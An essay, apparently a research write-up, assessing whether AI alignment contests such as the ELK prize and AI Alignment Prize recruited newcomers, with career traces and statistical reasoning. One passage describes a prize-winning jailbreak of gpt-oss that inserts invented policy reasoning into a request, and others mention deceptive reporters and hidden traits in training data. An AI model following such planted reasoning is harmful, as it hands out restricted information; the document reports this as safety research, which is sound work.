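Sam Marks won the largest award of the first round. ARC credits him with the idea of penalizing reporters whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed. The idea is illustrated by a series of burglaries in which the thief puts a screen in front of the camera showing the diamond still in its place. The screen goes up faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames and a viewer would notice nothing. The ninth and tenth burglaries are almost the same, but a reporter that imitates a human viewer will switch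 from "stolen" to "safe", because the tenth is the first that would fool the viewer. ARC objected that an AI might not store its knowledge in a form where small changes in the world look small. If it used sentences, for instance, adding "not" would be a tiny edit with a large effect on the meaning.

This is fairly sophisticated work, and Marks was still doing research on language models three years later. In 2025 he and Hilton wrote a paper with six others, listed on dblp as *Subliminal Learning*, on how models can pass on behavioral traits through hidden signals in training data. The subject is close to AI safety, but the author list doesn't show who employed them or what Marks was doing before January 2022.

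Thane Ruthenis later won $11,000 in another contest for an entry on goal misgeneralization, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, so he was still working on alignment at least some of the time a year after ELK. This suggests that contests can keep someone working on the subject beyond a single entry, though winning another prize is not the same as taking a job in AI safety.

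Viteri took part in public discussion of ELK before he won. Dalrymple, whom the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid for an earlier idea, commented under ARC's first list of winners that he had read a comment by Viteri before coming up with that idea, and would have been about half as likely to think of it otherwise. Dalrymple suggested that ARC give a quarter of his own prize to Viteri, and believed that it had.

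Dalrymple based the figure on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. Each person's share is the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first, because his comment alone produces no proposal. If he comes second, he adds a half, because he raises the chance of the idea from a half to one (taking the chance with both of them as one). His average is a quarter. Few contests could divide credit this carefully, and someone whose comment helped another entrant to win would usually not appear in the results.

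One winner, who had been on LessWrong "for like a month", commented under *Prizes for ELK proposals* that they were "extremely flattered" by the award and that it made them want to try harder at ELK. The prize was probably for one of the early ideas, because the comment goes on to dispute ARC's published objection to it. The winner may not have been new to the field, since a machine-learning researcher with a safety grant, for example, might never have needed the forum. Still, ARC had found somebody it might not otherwise have heard from.

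### Akash Wasil and Tamera Lanham

Akash Wasil entered the contest shortly after moving to Berkeley to learn about AI safety and longtermism, the view that the long-term future has great moral importance. ELK was one of his first encounters with AI safety, so he was very probably a newcomer. He later described what the contest did for him and for people around him.

Wasil got the most out of seeing how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) works. One person proposes a training method, another looks for a case in which it would fail, and the first tries to repair it. ARC had said in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that trying to solve ELK was a good way to "get into ARC's headspace", and this seems to have worked for Wasil. He also learned more about why alignment is difficult from having to explain why his own training method might produce a reporter that deceived people.

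According to Wasil, ELK was one of the main topics of conversation in the Berkeley safety community in January and February 2022. People discussed their proposals over lunch and dinner and went on weekend retreats about the problem, and many junior researchers used the contest as their first chance to find out whether theoretical work suited them. Wasil thought this led him to spend more time on alignment and helped him meet people to work with. These benefits didn't depend on winning, and some would have been available to people who never submitted a proposal.

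In January 2022 Wasil asked a friend, Tamera Lanham, to come to Berkeley and work on ELK with him. She came, got to know people in the safety community, and later moved there to build her technical skills. By the time Wasil wrote his account, she had a safety position as a research resident at Anthropic, where she worked on overseeing AI systems through the reasoning they write out. Wasil couldn't tell whether or when she would otherwise have had the chance to come, but his best guess was that ELK had greatly sped up her progress.

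Lanham's case is more specific than most claims about the contest because it involves a named person who was invited, moved and then got a job. However, the account comes from the friend who invited her, and he doesn't mention whether she submitted anything. She came to Berkeley because he invited her. The contest gave him a reason to invite her and gave them both something definite to work on when she arrived. ARC could not have learned any of this from the proposals alone.

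Wasil also had criticisms, several of them about what newcomers learned. He found the ELK report long and dense, with too little about how the problem fitted into a wider plan for alignment. He heard people ask whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, and where the powerful AI in the example was supposed to come from. He was unconvinced by ARC's insistence on the worst case, under which one counterexample is enough to reject a proposal. He would have found it more natural to ask how much each proposal reduced the risk.

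These complaints matter more if, as he believed, ELK strongly influenced how a new group of researchers approached alignment. He credited the contest with part of that influence and attributed the rest to other community-building efforts, which had expanded at about the same time, and to the shortage of concrete research problems. He had some sympathy with the argument that so much attention to ELK had reduced independent thinking. Another LessWrong member, who ranked the ELK report among the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the safety community, thought one of its merits was that it had focused so much attention on the same thing at once.

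### Counts, and the entrants nobody named

ARC received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes, so the entrants who submitted at least 165 proposals, or 84 percent, are missing from its results. Twenty-four of those proposals earned honorable mentions. ARC encouraged people to publish their own proposals, and some of these entrants did. One who had just learned they hadn't won posted a summary of their idea under the announcement, and others linked to theirs under the final results. Most of them used forum names, which are hard to match to a career.

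If the proposals came from roughly 165 people, as estimated earlier, then about 130 entrants are unknown.

| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| Known winners, including P | 33 |
| Winners with a confirmed career before the contest, after it and in 2026 | 1 (Hilton) |
| Confirmed newcomers among the winners | 0 |
| Winners confirmed in a safety position in 2026 | 1 (Hilton) |
| Winners confirmed as later hires by ARC | 1 (Hilton) |

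All the career figures in the table are minimums, because the careers of most of the other winners have not been traced yet. Many of them may have been newcomers or may now hold safety positions, so the table does not show that only one in 33 was a success.

A complete table of winners would still be a poor guide to where entrants went. People who already worked on alignment could more easily anticipate ARC's objections, so they were probably more likely to win. If so, a larger share of winners than of all entrants would hold safety positions today, and much of the difference would be due to people who already held such positions in 2021.

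ARC warned against reading too much into its decisions. It had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", and its standards had shifted somewhat between the first and second halves of the contest. It also said that some proposals that didn't win a prize contained interesting ideas. A newcomer with a promising but incomplete idea could easily have been among the 141 proposals that received nothing.

A count of winners would also miss people whom the contest affected in other ways. Wasil guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500, about three times the likely number of entrants. Some interested people may have been put off because ARC at first reserved the right to close the contest early. One reader commented that this made them much more hesitant to start, in case the contest ended before they had submitted anything. The count would also miss Wasil and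 Lanham, although the most detailed account of how the contest affected individuals is about them.

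## Where entrants to other alignment contests went

Alexander Turner won his first award in the AI Alignment Prize while a graduate student researching molecule design, and he later became a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Of the known winners, he comes closest to the kind of newcomer that supporters of contests hope to find. But he had developed the winning idea for an internship application, so he was already trying to get into the field. Much less is on record about winners of the other contests. The biggest gap concerns the students who entered the Distillation Contest, because nearly all of them were probably newcomers.

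### The winners of the AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize gave 17 awards to 14 people. The organizers listed each winner's affiliation in the first two rounds, so these winners are easier to identify than those of the ELK prize.

| Winner | Rounds won | Affiliation the organizers gave |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | 1, 2, 4 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Vanessa Kosoy | 1, 2, 3 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
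| Tobias Baumann | 1 | Foundational Research Institute |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 1 | Foundational Research Institute |
| Tom Everitt | 2 | Australian National University and DeepMind |
| Marcus Hutter | 2 | Australian National University |
| Stuart Armstrong | 2 | Future of Humanity Institute |
| John Maxwell | 1 | Unaffiliated |
| Alex Mennen | 1 | Unaffiliated |
| Alex Zhu | 2 | Unaffiliated |
| Alexander Turner | 3, 4 | None given |
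| Abram Demski | 4 | None given |
| Ryan Carey | 4 | None given |
| Wei Dai | 4 | None given |

At least half of the winners were therefore affiliated with an institution. The three unaffiliated winners seem most likely to have been newcomers, but they may still have been through a safety program. In a comment under the first-round *Announcement*, Mennen recalled coming up with one of his winning ideas at AI Summer Fellows 2017, a few months before the prize opened. If that program counts as a research fellowship, he wasn't a newcomer.

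Maxwell's and Demski's names both appear among the ELK winners four years later, presumably referring to the same two people. This suggests that Maxwell, who was unaffiliated in 2018, kept working on alignment in some form. It doesn't show that he ever held a safety position, since people can enter contests in their spare time for years.

The prize could still lead winners who already worked in the field to write more. Garrabrant said that his first winning post had sat in his drafts folder for months, about 20 percent finished, and that he probably wouldn't have completed it without the prize. He also credited writing it with getting him started on publishing his ideas, and with all the posts he had written since.

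Some of the entrants who won nothing can also be identified, because the organizers accepted entries in the comments on their own posts. Alexey Turchin submitted a paper on military AI for the second round and another on dangerous AI before 2030 for the third. An entrant who signed as Roland posted three texts on strategy for the third round and had evidently entered before. So at least a few people kept entering without winning a prize. Anyone who wanted to follow up the losing entrants could start from these threads, but couldn't do the same for most of the ELK proposals.

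### The exchange about spare time

After the fourth round, a LessWrong staff member looked through the awards, counted 16, and found no winner with a full-time project outside AI alignment. As far as the staff member could tell, all the winners either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to give it their full attention.

Turner replied that he had been an exception. During the third round he was researching computational molecule design and finishing his coursework, and he developed his entry in his spare time. In January 2019, after winning twice, he still had no research funding during the school year and spent part of his time as a teaching assistant.

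When the staff member asked how much time the entry had taken, Turner estimated 5 to 10 hours a week, on and off over a few months, plus the time he spent thinking about it on walks, in the shower and in class when he was bored. He had the core idea within his first hour of thinking about "Concrete Problems", a well-known paper that lists open questions in AI safety. A second piece he submitted for the same round took about 13 hours. He spent five hours working out the solution, partly on a flight, and the rest formalizing it and making it presentable.

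The staff member had thought a winning entry would take about a month of work. Turner's second piece took less than two working days, although he had already been thinking about the subject for months. His answer suggests that a person with other commitments could win, but had to care enough about the problem to think about it constantly without pay.

One of the organizers, almost certainly Slepnev, answered that he had got into the subject in much the same way, by thinking about it for fun in his spare time. In the same comment, he proposed spending the money on beginners instead. Turner was an odd example to draw that conclusion from, because a competition had worked reasonably well for him as a beginner, although it had not got him started.

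### Turner before and after the prize

*Swimming Upstream*, Turner's essay on his change of career, describes how he started. In January, probably of 2018, he was curious about AI safety but did not expect to get involved soon. He believed he had to "labor and study for long years before becoming worthy". The same attitude worried ARC four years later, when it thought good candidates were ruling themselves out. Turner overcame it without a contest. He decided to pursue safety research even though it put his graduate career and tens of thousands of dollars in loans at risk.

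His first project was whitelisting, which limits an AI's side effects to a list of permitted ones. He developed it for his application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, and then extended it as the final project for a statistics course. He also entered it in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize and won the $2,500 second prize.

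The prize probably did not get Turner the internship. The organizers announced the third-round winners on July 15, 2018. CHAI (2019) called him a former intern when it reported his next award in January 2019, and Turner has written that he interned there over several summers. His first summer there was therefore almost certainly 2018, and he would have needed a place before the results came out. He was probably a newcomer when he developed whitelisting, but he may already have had the internship when he entered the contest. He was no longer a newcomer by the fourth round, in which he won $7,500.

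Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists a $30,000 grant to Turner for his thesis, three months after his second award. The fund pays for work on long-term risks, so his recent first prize could have helped his application. However, the winning paper was public, so the fund could judge the work for itself. He had also worked at CHAI by then, which would have mattered to a funder at least as much as a prize that had closed in January.

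Turner went on to complete a PhD, with two papers selected as spotlights at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2020 and 2021. He then returned to CHAI as a postdoc, and by November 2023 he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He had also begun supervising newcomers at MATS in early 2023, and his MATS mentor profile, *Alex Turner*, lists research from several of his teams. One team introduced steering vectors, a way of changing a language model's behavior by adding numbers to its internal state while it runs. Counting contest winners leaves out what a recruit adds to the field by training other recruits.

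The idea that won Turner first prize has mattered much less so far. Attainable utility preservation penalizes an AI for actions that change how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The reasoning is that a bomb matters because it ruins what people can do with their lives, while the same bomb in an empty desert would hardly matter. In October 2024 Turner wrote fondly of this research but said it had not yet made a difference to advanced AI, which had developed differently than he expected. Still, if the purpose of the prize was to find people, the organizers chose very well.

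Turner's position in 2026 is harder to classify. He resigned from Google DeepMind after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that, as he explained in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), had no restrictions against killer robots or mass surveillance. In July, Kanchwala (2026) quoted him in *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience* as saying "I'm unemployed right now". A count of people in safety positions that month would have excluded him, even though he had entered the field eight years earlier and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. His MATS profile lists Google DeepMind as his employer, so a count based on public profiles could have wrongly included him as still working there.

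### Students in the Distillation Contest

The Distillation Contest was open only to students. Few undergraduates have held a safety position, so almost all of the entrants were probably newcomers.

| | Berkeley | Other universities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled in the interest form | 30 | 135 | 165 |
| Entered | 5 | 43 | 48 |
| Entries as a share of interest forms | 17% | 32% | 29% |

The percentages are approximate, because some entrants may never have filled in the form. But the difference between Berkeley and the other 25 universities is large. The organizer advertised hardest at Berkeley, with two part-time helpers and flyers in the common areas used by computer science and mathematics students. Nearly half of Berkeley's entrants, presumably two out of five, found the contest through a flyer. Flyers may attract many students who are curious enough to fill in a form but not to write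 an essay during exams. Entrants from elsewhere most often heard about the contest through online advertising, followed by a local effective altruism or AI safety group.

Students who hear of a contest from a local AI safety group already have some connection to the field, so it matters how many entrants had none. Most of Berkeley's five entrants had never been in contact with the student group that ran the contest. One of these students won $500, and must have been either Sasha Sato or Yash Dave, the only Berkeley students to win that amount. The same organizer had earlier held a smaller contest at Berkeley, where two of the seven entries came from talented computer science students who were new to AI safety and wanted to learn more.

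By the time the organizer announced the results, a few weeks after the contest, a couple of the new people had joined summer reading groups or come to social events, and one was about to attend an effective altruism conference. None of this amounts to a position in AI safety, but it's about as much as anyone could expect from undergraduates in that time.

The organizer also used the results for talent-scouting. Some people asked for the winners' contact details to invite them to events. Others asked for promising students to mentor or recommend for opportunities, and the organizer could point to a student's entry as evidence of promise. ARC had mainly wanted to find its own employees, while EA Berkeley had no jobs to offer and acted as a go-between. Somebody had to keep answering these requests after the prizes had gone out, which is difficult for a student group because its members graduate.

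Adam Khoja of Berkeley won first prize for explaining John Wentworth's research program on selection theorems, which concerns the kinds of agents that training or evolution tends to produce. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second for explaining how a single small change can make a neural network misclassify many different images. The six winners of $500 were Sato, Dave, Callum McDougall (Cambridge), Jasper Day (Edinburgh), Harrison Gietz (Louisiana State) and Chinmay Deshpande (Harvard). Three of the eight winners were from Berkeley, which had only five entries.

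The organizer's records of these students end in the summer of 2022. The organizer planned to send group leaders at the other universities a feedback form asking whether the contest had brought them new members too, but doesn't seem to have published any answers. A follow-up would have to trace the winners one by one. It would be fairly easy to begin, since the university of each of the eight is known, and most of them have probably graduated by now. It would also reveal more than a follow-up of the AI Alignment Prize, because these students had not yet chosen a career.

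### AI Alignment Awards

AI Alignment Awards attracted a more mixed group. Its seven final prizes went to ten people.

| Winner | Problem | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Elliott Thornley | Shutdown | $16,000 |
| Thane Ruthenis | Goal misgeneralization | $11,000 |
| Maximilian Snyder | Shutdown | $11,000 |
| Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | Goal misgeneralization | $6,000 |
| Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen | Shutdown | $6,000 |
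| Elliot Nelson | Shutdown | $6,000 |
| Paul de Font-Reaulx | Goal misgeneralization | $5,000 |

The results post includes abstracts and judges' comments but does not list employers or universities. Two of the ten had a known connection to earlier alignment contests. Ruthenis had won a prize in the ELK contest, and Perez was the advisor who took no share of his team's money. Neither fact shows whether the person was a newcomer. The post has even less information about the other eight.

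The winners' plans are a little clearer. Thornley, who proposed training an AI to have no preference about when people shut it down, wrote at the end of his abstract that he intended to keep investigating. De Font-Reaulx hoped to connect his ideas about human values more closely with existing alignment research. Most contest entries reveal less than this, but someone could plan another paper on alignment while working in any field.

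The contest's choice of judges may have affected who entered. When the organizers announced it, a machine-learning researcher objected that the panel would look very strange to people outside the alignment community. After a quick search, the researcher could find only one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference among the four judges. The researcher guessed that more than 60 percent of the people in their lab would take the prize as a sign that alignment had money but little expertise, or didn't care for ordinary academic research. Another commenter agreed and thought that large sums and subjective criteria would make the problem worse.

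The organizers replied that they wanted more people to think about questions at the core of alignment. They hadn't designed the contest to attract established researchers, and were happy for others to run contests that did. They had chosen judges who had thought hard about the two problems, which few people had done.

The list of winners fits this description. Only the team of four had run experiments on language models, and one of its members, Perez, already knew the organizers. The other winners submitted theorems, mathematical frameworks and proposals. The judges may have put off experimental researchers, as the critic feared, but the questions also favored theory. No one can separate the two effects without knowing who submitted the other 111 entries. One commenter on the results, apparently an entrant, said the contest had been worth it because it forced them to read more about how complex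 the alignment problem is.

One of the contest's two contacts was called Akash, almost certainly Akash Wasil, who had entered the ELK contest as a newcomer earlier in 2022. The organizer of the Distillation Contest also thanked an Akash, probably the same person, for his help. Within a year, Wasil had gone from entering an alignment contest to running one. This counts as a safety position only if somebody paid him for it, but it is a form of recruitment that would not appear in a list of winners.

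### Machine-learning competitions

Some contests set problems that a machine-learning engineer can attempt without knowing much about alignment. Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize submitted tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. Entrants to the Trojan Detection Challenge looked for hidden behaviors planted in neural networks, and SafeBench gave prizes for new ways of measuring the safety of AI systems.

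The commenter who agreed with the criticism of AI Alignment Awards was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, and thought that contest partly avoided the same problems. Its criteria were more precise, its panel was larger and more varied, and it used reviewers from outside the panel. These features should make a contest more attractive to people who work in other areas of machine learning. They could also make it easier to take part without becoming interested in safety, because an engineer can enjoy a well-defined technical puzzle and then move on.

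It is unknown which of these happens more often. The organizers of these three contests don't seem to have published how many participants were newcomers or how many later took safety positions. The ELK results show that the winners' names alone would not answer the question.

The largest recent example is a 2025 challenge on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants looked for ways to make gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI had released, behave unsafely. Nils Durner, a member of one of the prize-winning teams, reported more than 600 submissions. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* covers talks at the closing workshop by fifteen teams of prizewinners and honorable mentions, some of them speaking in the evening from Europe or India.

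Durner's favorite project, by Charles Ye and Jasmine C., added invented reasoning to a user's request, such as a claim that company policy allows restricted information for anyone with a lucky coin. Ye and his teammate examined the model's internal activity and found that it represented the planted text in the same way as its own reasoning about policy. The trick also worked on another OpenAI model. This is close to what a safety researcher does at work, and the staff from leading AI companies who had helped organize and judge the challenge could see it.

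The talks gave employers a good opportunity to scout for talent, though Durner doesn't mention any job offers. They also reached only fifteen teams, equivalent to about 2.5 percent of the submissions, and he says nothing about the rest.

The workshop's opening speakers included Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic. He is very probably the Sam Marks who won the largest first-round award in the ELK contest. If so, at least two of the 33 known ELK winners held safety positions more than two years after the contest.

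### What the contests recorded, side by side

Contest organizers could have kept better records of where entrants went. AI Safety Camp, a program in which teams of newcomers work on research projects for several weeks, told the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019 that it surveyed participants right after each camp and at regular intervals afterward to measure effects on career decisions and new collaborations. The fund's reviewer still wasn't sure whether the earlier camps had led to significant results, perhaps because the reviewer knew few people in Europe, where the camps took place. But the surveys at least gave the camp a way to find out, and contest organizers, who have every entrant's email address, could send similar ones for almost nothing.

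The table counts winners, or the best-known group of winners where the full list is unavailable. A zero means that there are no confirmed cases, and the true figures are almost certainly higher.

| Contest | People counted | Confirmed or probable newcomers | In a safety position two or more years later | In a safety position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 14 winners | 1 (7%) | 1 (7%) | 0 |
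| ELK prize | 33 known winners | 0 | 2 (6%) | 1 (3%) |
| Distillation Contest | 8 top winners | Probably most | 0 confirmed | 0 confirmed |
| AI Alignment Awards | 10 winners | 0 confirmed | 0 confirmed | 0 confirmed |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, Trojan Detection Challenge, SafeBench | No figures | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kaggle red-teaming challenge | 15 teams that gave talks | Unknown | Too early | Unknown |

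The similar percentages for the first two contests are based on three people, Turner, Hilton and Marks. Turner is the only probable newcomer among them, and he is missing from the last column because he had resigned. Several of the AI Alignment Prize's established winners may well still work in the field, but they had jobs there before they entered the contest.

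## Whether they would have joined the field anyway

A winner who takes a safety job may have been heading for one before the contest. The contests' published results are not enough to determine how often this happened, because they cover few people and don't include what those people would otherwise have done. Studies of competitions in other fields suggest that contests mostly attract people who are already interested, but that winning one can help an unknown entrant get backing.

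### Defining the effect

Each entrant has some chance of holding a safety position a few years after the contest. The same person would have had some chance, perhaps a lower one, if the contest had never taken place. The contest's effect is the difference between these chances, added up over everyone who entered:

effect = sum over entrants of (chance with the contest − chance without it)

The number of people a contest recruits who would not otherwise have joined the field can be estimated by adding up how much it changes each entrant's chance of joining. A student whose chance rises from 10 to 30 percent adds 0.2, so five such students add up to one counterfactual recruit, even though nobody could say which of them it was. Someone who already works in the field adds almost nothing, and an entrant who gives up on the field after a rejection lowers the total.

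In a hypothetical contest with 30 winners, 12 of them hold safety positions five years later. If ten of those 12 would have done so anyway, the contest's effect on the winners was two people. The organizer could truthfully report that 40 percent of winners now work in safety, but the contest would be responsible for only one in six of those careers. The effect depends heavily on how many of the 12 would have joined anyway, which nobody can observe. If 11 would have, the effect is one person, and if eight would have, it is four.

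Suppose the contest also had 150 entrants who won nothing. If rejection made each of them 2 percentage points less likely to enter the field, the field would lose three of them, more than the two people it gained among the winners. If working on an entry instead made each of them 2 points more likely to enter, the field would gain five people in total, including the two winners. A count of winners would be the same in both cases.

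The time gained when a contest brings people into the field sooner should be counted separately, in years. If four of the ten who would have joined anyway arrived 18 months sooner, the contest gained six years of work. Tamera Lanham's move into the field may belong in this total, since the friend who invited her to Berkeley guessed that ELK had greatly sped up her progress.

Even a correct total can overstate how many people a contest adds to the field. When a winner takes the last place in a fellowship, another applicant is turned away, and the field gains an extra person only if that applicant finds another way in.

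### Why success stories mislead

People who choose to enter a contest were usually interested beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether the contest recruited them. The same is true of high school science fairs in the United States. In *High school science fair*, Grinnell, Dalley and Reisch (2022) cite their earlier finding that 75 to 80 percent of participants in the last two years of school wanted a career in science or engineering, compared with just under half of those in ninth grade. The fairs may have raised students' interest, but at least some of the difference probably comes from uninterested students dropping out, since they mostly took part in the ninth and tenth grades. It is also unclear whether a contest drew Alexander Turner into AI safety, because he had developed his first winning idea for an internship application.

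Successes are also easier to find. An organizer will probably hear about a winner who joined a well-known lab, but not about an engineer who spent a weekend on ELK and went back to building websites. Checking whether current researchers once entered contests would miss the engineer too.

The field's growth after 2022 also makes it harder to tell whether entrants would have joined anyway. Someone who entered the ELK prize in January 2022 could later apply to programs that didn't exist at the time, including OpenAI's fellowship and the UK AI Security Institute's grants. New openings improve everyone's chance of joining the field, whether or not they entered a contest, so comparing entrants' jobs in 2021 and 2026 would overstate the contest's effect. The fair comparison is with similar people who were trying to join the field at the same time but didn't enter the contest.

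All three biases make contests look better than they are, but counting entrants leaves out people who became interested without submitting anything.

### What participants have said about it

Vanessa Kosoy gave the clearest statement that the AI Alignment Prize had changed what someone did. When the prize closed, she wrote that without it she would probably not have written her essay on the learning-theoretic research agenda, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but such an essay seemed suitable for the prize. She thought writing it had been the right use of her time regardless of the prize.

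Her account is believable because she explains how the prize overcame a particular reluctance. But it is evidence of the prize's effect on her essay, not on her career. The organizers listed her with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when she won in the first round, so her chance of being in the field was close to one with or without the prize, and she adds roughly zero in the formula above.

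Other comments in the same discussion suggest weaker effects. One person considered writing more in the hope of winning money, but did no extra work. Another, who became discouraged in the second round, thought they would probably have stopped if the prize had been their only motive. They cared about the problem for other reasons, so they might well have worked on it without a prize.

People's accounts of how a contest affected their careers are harder to trust than their accounts of how it affected an essay. They can remember whether they already had an unfinished draft, but they have to imagine which jobs they would have applied for without the contest. Winners may also give the contest too much credit out of gratitude, and people who have left the field are less likely to be asked.

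An organizer could reduce the problem of hindsight by asking entrants on the entry form how likely they are to be working in AI safety in two years if their entry wins nothing. The organizer could then compare the average answer with what happened. Entrants would misjudge their chances, and the growth of the field would still distort the result. The question would also come too late to measure any effect of reading about the contest. But it would take almost no effort to add, and entrants couldn't adjust their answers to fit the careers they ended up with.

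### Comparing people on either side of the award line

The best feasible test would compare people who narrowly won a prize with people who narrowly missed one. Judges often have to draw a somewhat arbitrary line between entries of similar quality, so the two groups should have had similar ability and interest beforehand. They also face the same job market afterward. If more of the narrow winners end up in safety positions, winning probably caused the difference. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

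ELK is the obvious contest for this test, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions. Only ARC could run the test, because it didn't publish the names of the people who received honorable mentions. The calculation below counts each award as one person, ignoring teams and repeat winners.

Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of finding an effect that isn't there, and want an 80 percent chance of finding one that is. To meet both standards, the true gap between the groups must be about 2.80 standard errors (1.96 for the first and 0.84 for the second). If about half of these people now hold safety positions, each person's outcome has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The calculation is then:

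standard error = √(0.25 × (1/32 + 1/24)) = 0.135

smallest gap reliably detected = 2.80 × 0.135 = 0.378

The test would therefore reliably detect only gaps of about 38 percentage points or more. If half of the people with honorable mentions were now in the field, nearly nine in ten prizewinners would have to be. A 10-point effect would be a good result for a contest, but the test would detect it only about one time in nine. If only one in ten people with honorable mentions had entered the field, the smallest reliably detectable gap would fall to about 30 points.

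Combining contests doesn't help much either. The table uses the same method and again assumes a base rate near one half.

| Groups compared | Winners | Honorable mentions | Smallest gap reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELK prize | 32 | 24 | 38 points |
| ELK prize, Distillation Contest and AI Alignment Awards together | 56 | 32 | 31 points |
| Invented contest | 100 | 100 | 20 points |
| Larger invented contest | 392 | 392 | 10 points |

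ELK's award line was also less arbitrary than the test requires, because people who already worked on alignment were probably more likely to win a prize. ARC could limit the comparison to newcomers, but that would make the sample even smaller. Leaving out the winners who were well above the line would shrink the groups further.

Even a perfect version of this test would measure the effect of winning, not of holding the contest, because people in both groups had read the ELK report, worked on a proposal and received some recognition from ARC. If the contest persuaded half of each group to take up alignment, the test would show no difference between them. If winning had no effect but missing out discouraged people, the test would show a positive difference even though the contest had only put people off alignment.

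To measure a contest's effect, an organizer needs a comparison group that wasn't offered the contest. The organizer could advertise at randomly chosen universities and, years later, compare how many students from those and other universities had entered the field. The Distillation Contest's organizer chose to advertise hardest at Berkeley, so a comparison between its universities wouldn't be fair. Random advertising would fix that, but with only 48 entries, an effect would have to be very large to be detectable.

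### What winning does in other competitions

Economists have run the award-line test on much larger competitions. The International Mathematical Olympiad awards medals to high school students based only on their points. The medal thresholds change each year, and contestants don't know them while solving the problems. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) used these thresholds to test whether a medal affects a student's later career in mathematics.

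They traced the 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, 22 percent of whom later earned a PhD in mathematics. They then pooled students near the bronze, silver and gold cutoffs. This gave them 5,208 observations, since a student could be counted at more than one cutoff. About 28 percent of this sample earned a mathematics PhD, and students just above a cutoff were 1.4 percentage points more likely to do so than similar students just below it. The standard error was 2.5 points, so the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 3.5 points to a rise of about 6.

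Agarwal and Gaule concluded that a better medal appeared to make no additional difference, but called their estimates generally very imprecise. The results for single medals are even less informative. At the gold line, with 352 observations, the standard error was almost 16 points. At the bronze line, students who narrowly won a medal were 11 points less likely to earn the PhD. That result may well be due to chance, since it was one of many estimates and there is no obvious reason a bronze medal would discourage anyone from pursuing mathematics.

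These students and their future universities probably learn little from a medal, because the students' countries had already selected them as some of their best young mathematicians. A contest win probably also reveals little about an alignment researcher with an established job. A newcomer without a degree or contacts in the field should have more to gain from winning.

Startup founders are closer to that position. In *Reducing Information Frictions in Venture Capital*, Howell (2017) studied 87 American competitions in which founders present their businesses to judges, usually for 5 to 15 minutes. The 4,328 participating businesses were about two years old on average, and 24 percent later raised money from private investors. Howell had the judges' private rankings, so she could compare businesses just above and just below the cutoff in each round.

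Winning a round raised a business's chance of getting outside investment by 9 to 13 percentage points. Howell's most cautious estimate was 8.5 points, about a third of the average chance. When she compared only businesses within one or two places of the cutoff for winning, the effect was 16 or 17 points.

The prize money explains little of this. Winning an average cash prize of $73,000 had a smaller effect than winning only a preliminary round, and winning a final round helped most when it came without cash. Investments by the judges explain little of it either, since a judge or a judge's firm invested in only 0.2 percent of the possible pairings of judge and business. Howell concluded that winning helped mainly by certifying a business's quality to investors who would otherwise have found it hard to assess.

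If this carries over to alignment, publishing the list of winners may help newcomers more than the prize money does. ARC could then have helped the people with honorable mentions by offering to publish their names, at almost no extra cost. But recognition is useful only if someone is looking for people to fund or hire. The founders Howell studied could approach many investors, while few organizations were hiring alignment researchers in early 2022.

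The founders had also started their businesses before they competed, so Howell measured whether winning helped them raise money, not whether competitions led people to become founders. Winning had a much smaller and less certain effect on whether the business survived than on fundraising. In alignment, the equivalent would be a prize that helps a committed newcomer get a first grant, which may mostly speed up their progress.

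Competitions can also push people out. A later study, *Learning from Feedback* (Howell 2021), looked at those of these competitions that privately told founders how they had ranked. It compared their low- and high-ranked losers with similar losers who never learned their rank. Negative feedback made founders 13 percent more likely to abandon the business, which was presumably a sensible decision for some of them. A contest that tells weak entrants where they stand may likewise spare them a year of work that doesn't suit them, but it may also drive away people who would have improved with help.

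### Whether prizes and competitions attract newcomers

Prizes may also affect people who never competed for them. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes and 11,539 topics that prizewinners were known for. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown in the same way for ten years before the prize. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were gaining about 37 percent more new researchers than the matched topics. Nearly half of these newcomers were publishing their first paper.

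This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes a prize will draw attention to a neglected subject, but Jin and colleagues describe their tests as non-causal. A committee may give a prize to a topic because its members can tell it is about to grow quickly, and matching on past growth can't rule that out. About 40 percent of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matched group.

The prizes in the study include the Turing Award and the Wolf Prize, which honor past work and carry far more prestige than any alignment contest. An open contest instead asks strangers to attempt a problem, so the study is more relevant to announcing winners than to inviting entries. It supports the idea that a list of winners can attract readers who never competed, as one LessWrong reader said the AI Alignment Prize's first list had done. However, Jin and colleagues counted anyone publishing on a topic for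 the first time, including established scientists who had moved from another topic, so some of the growth may have come at the expense of neighboring subjects.

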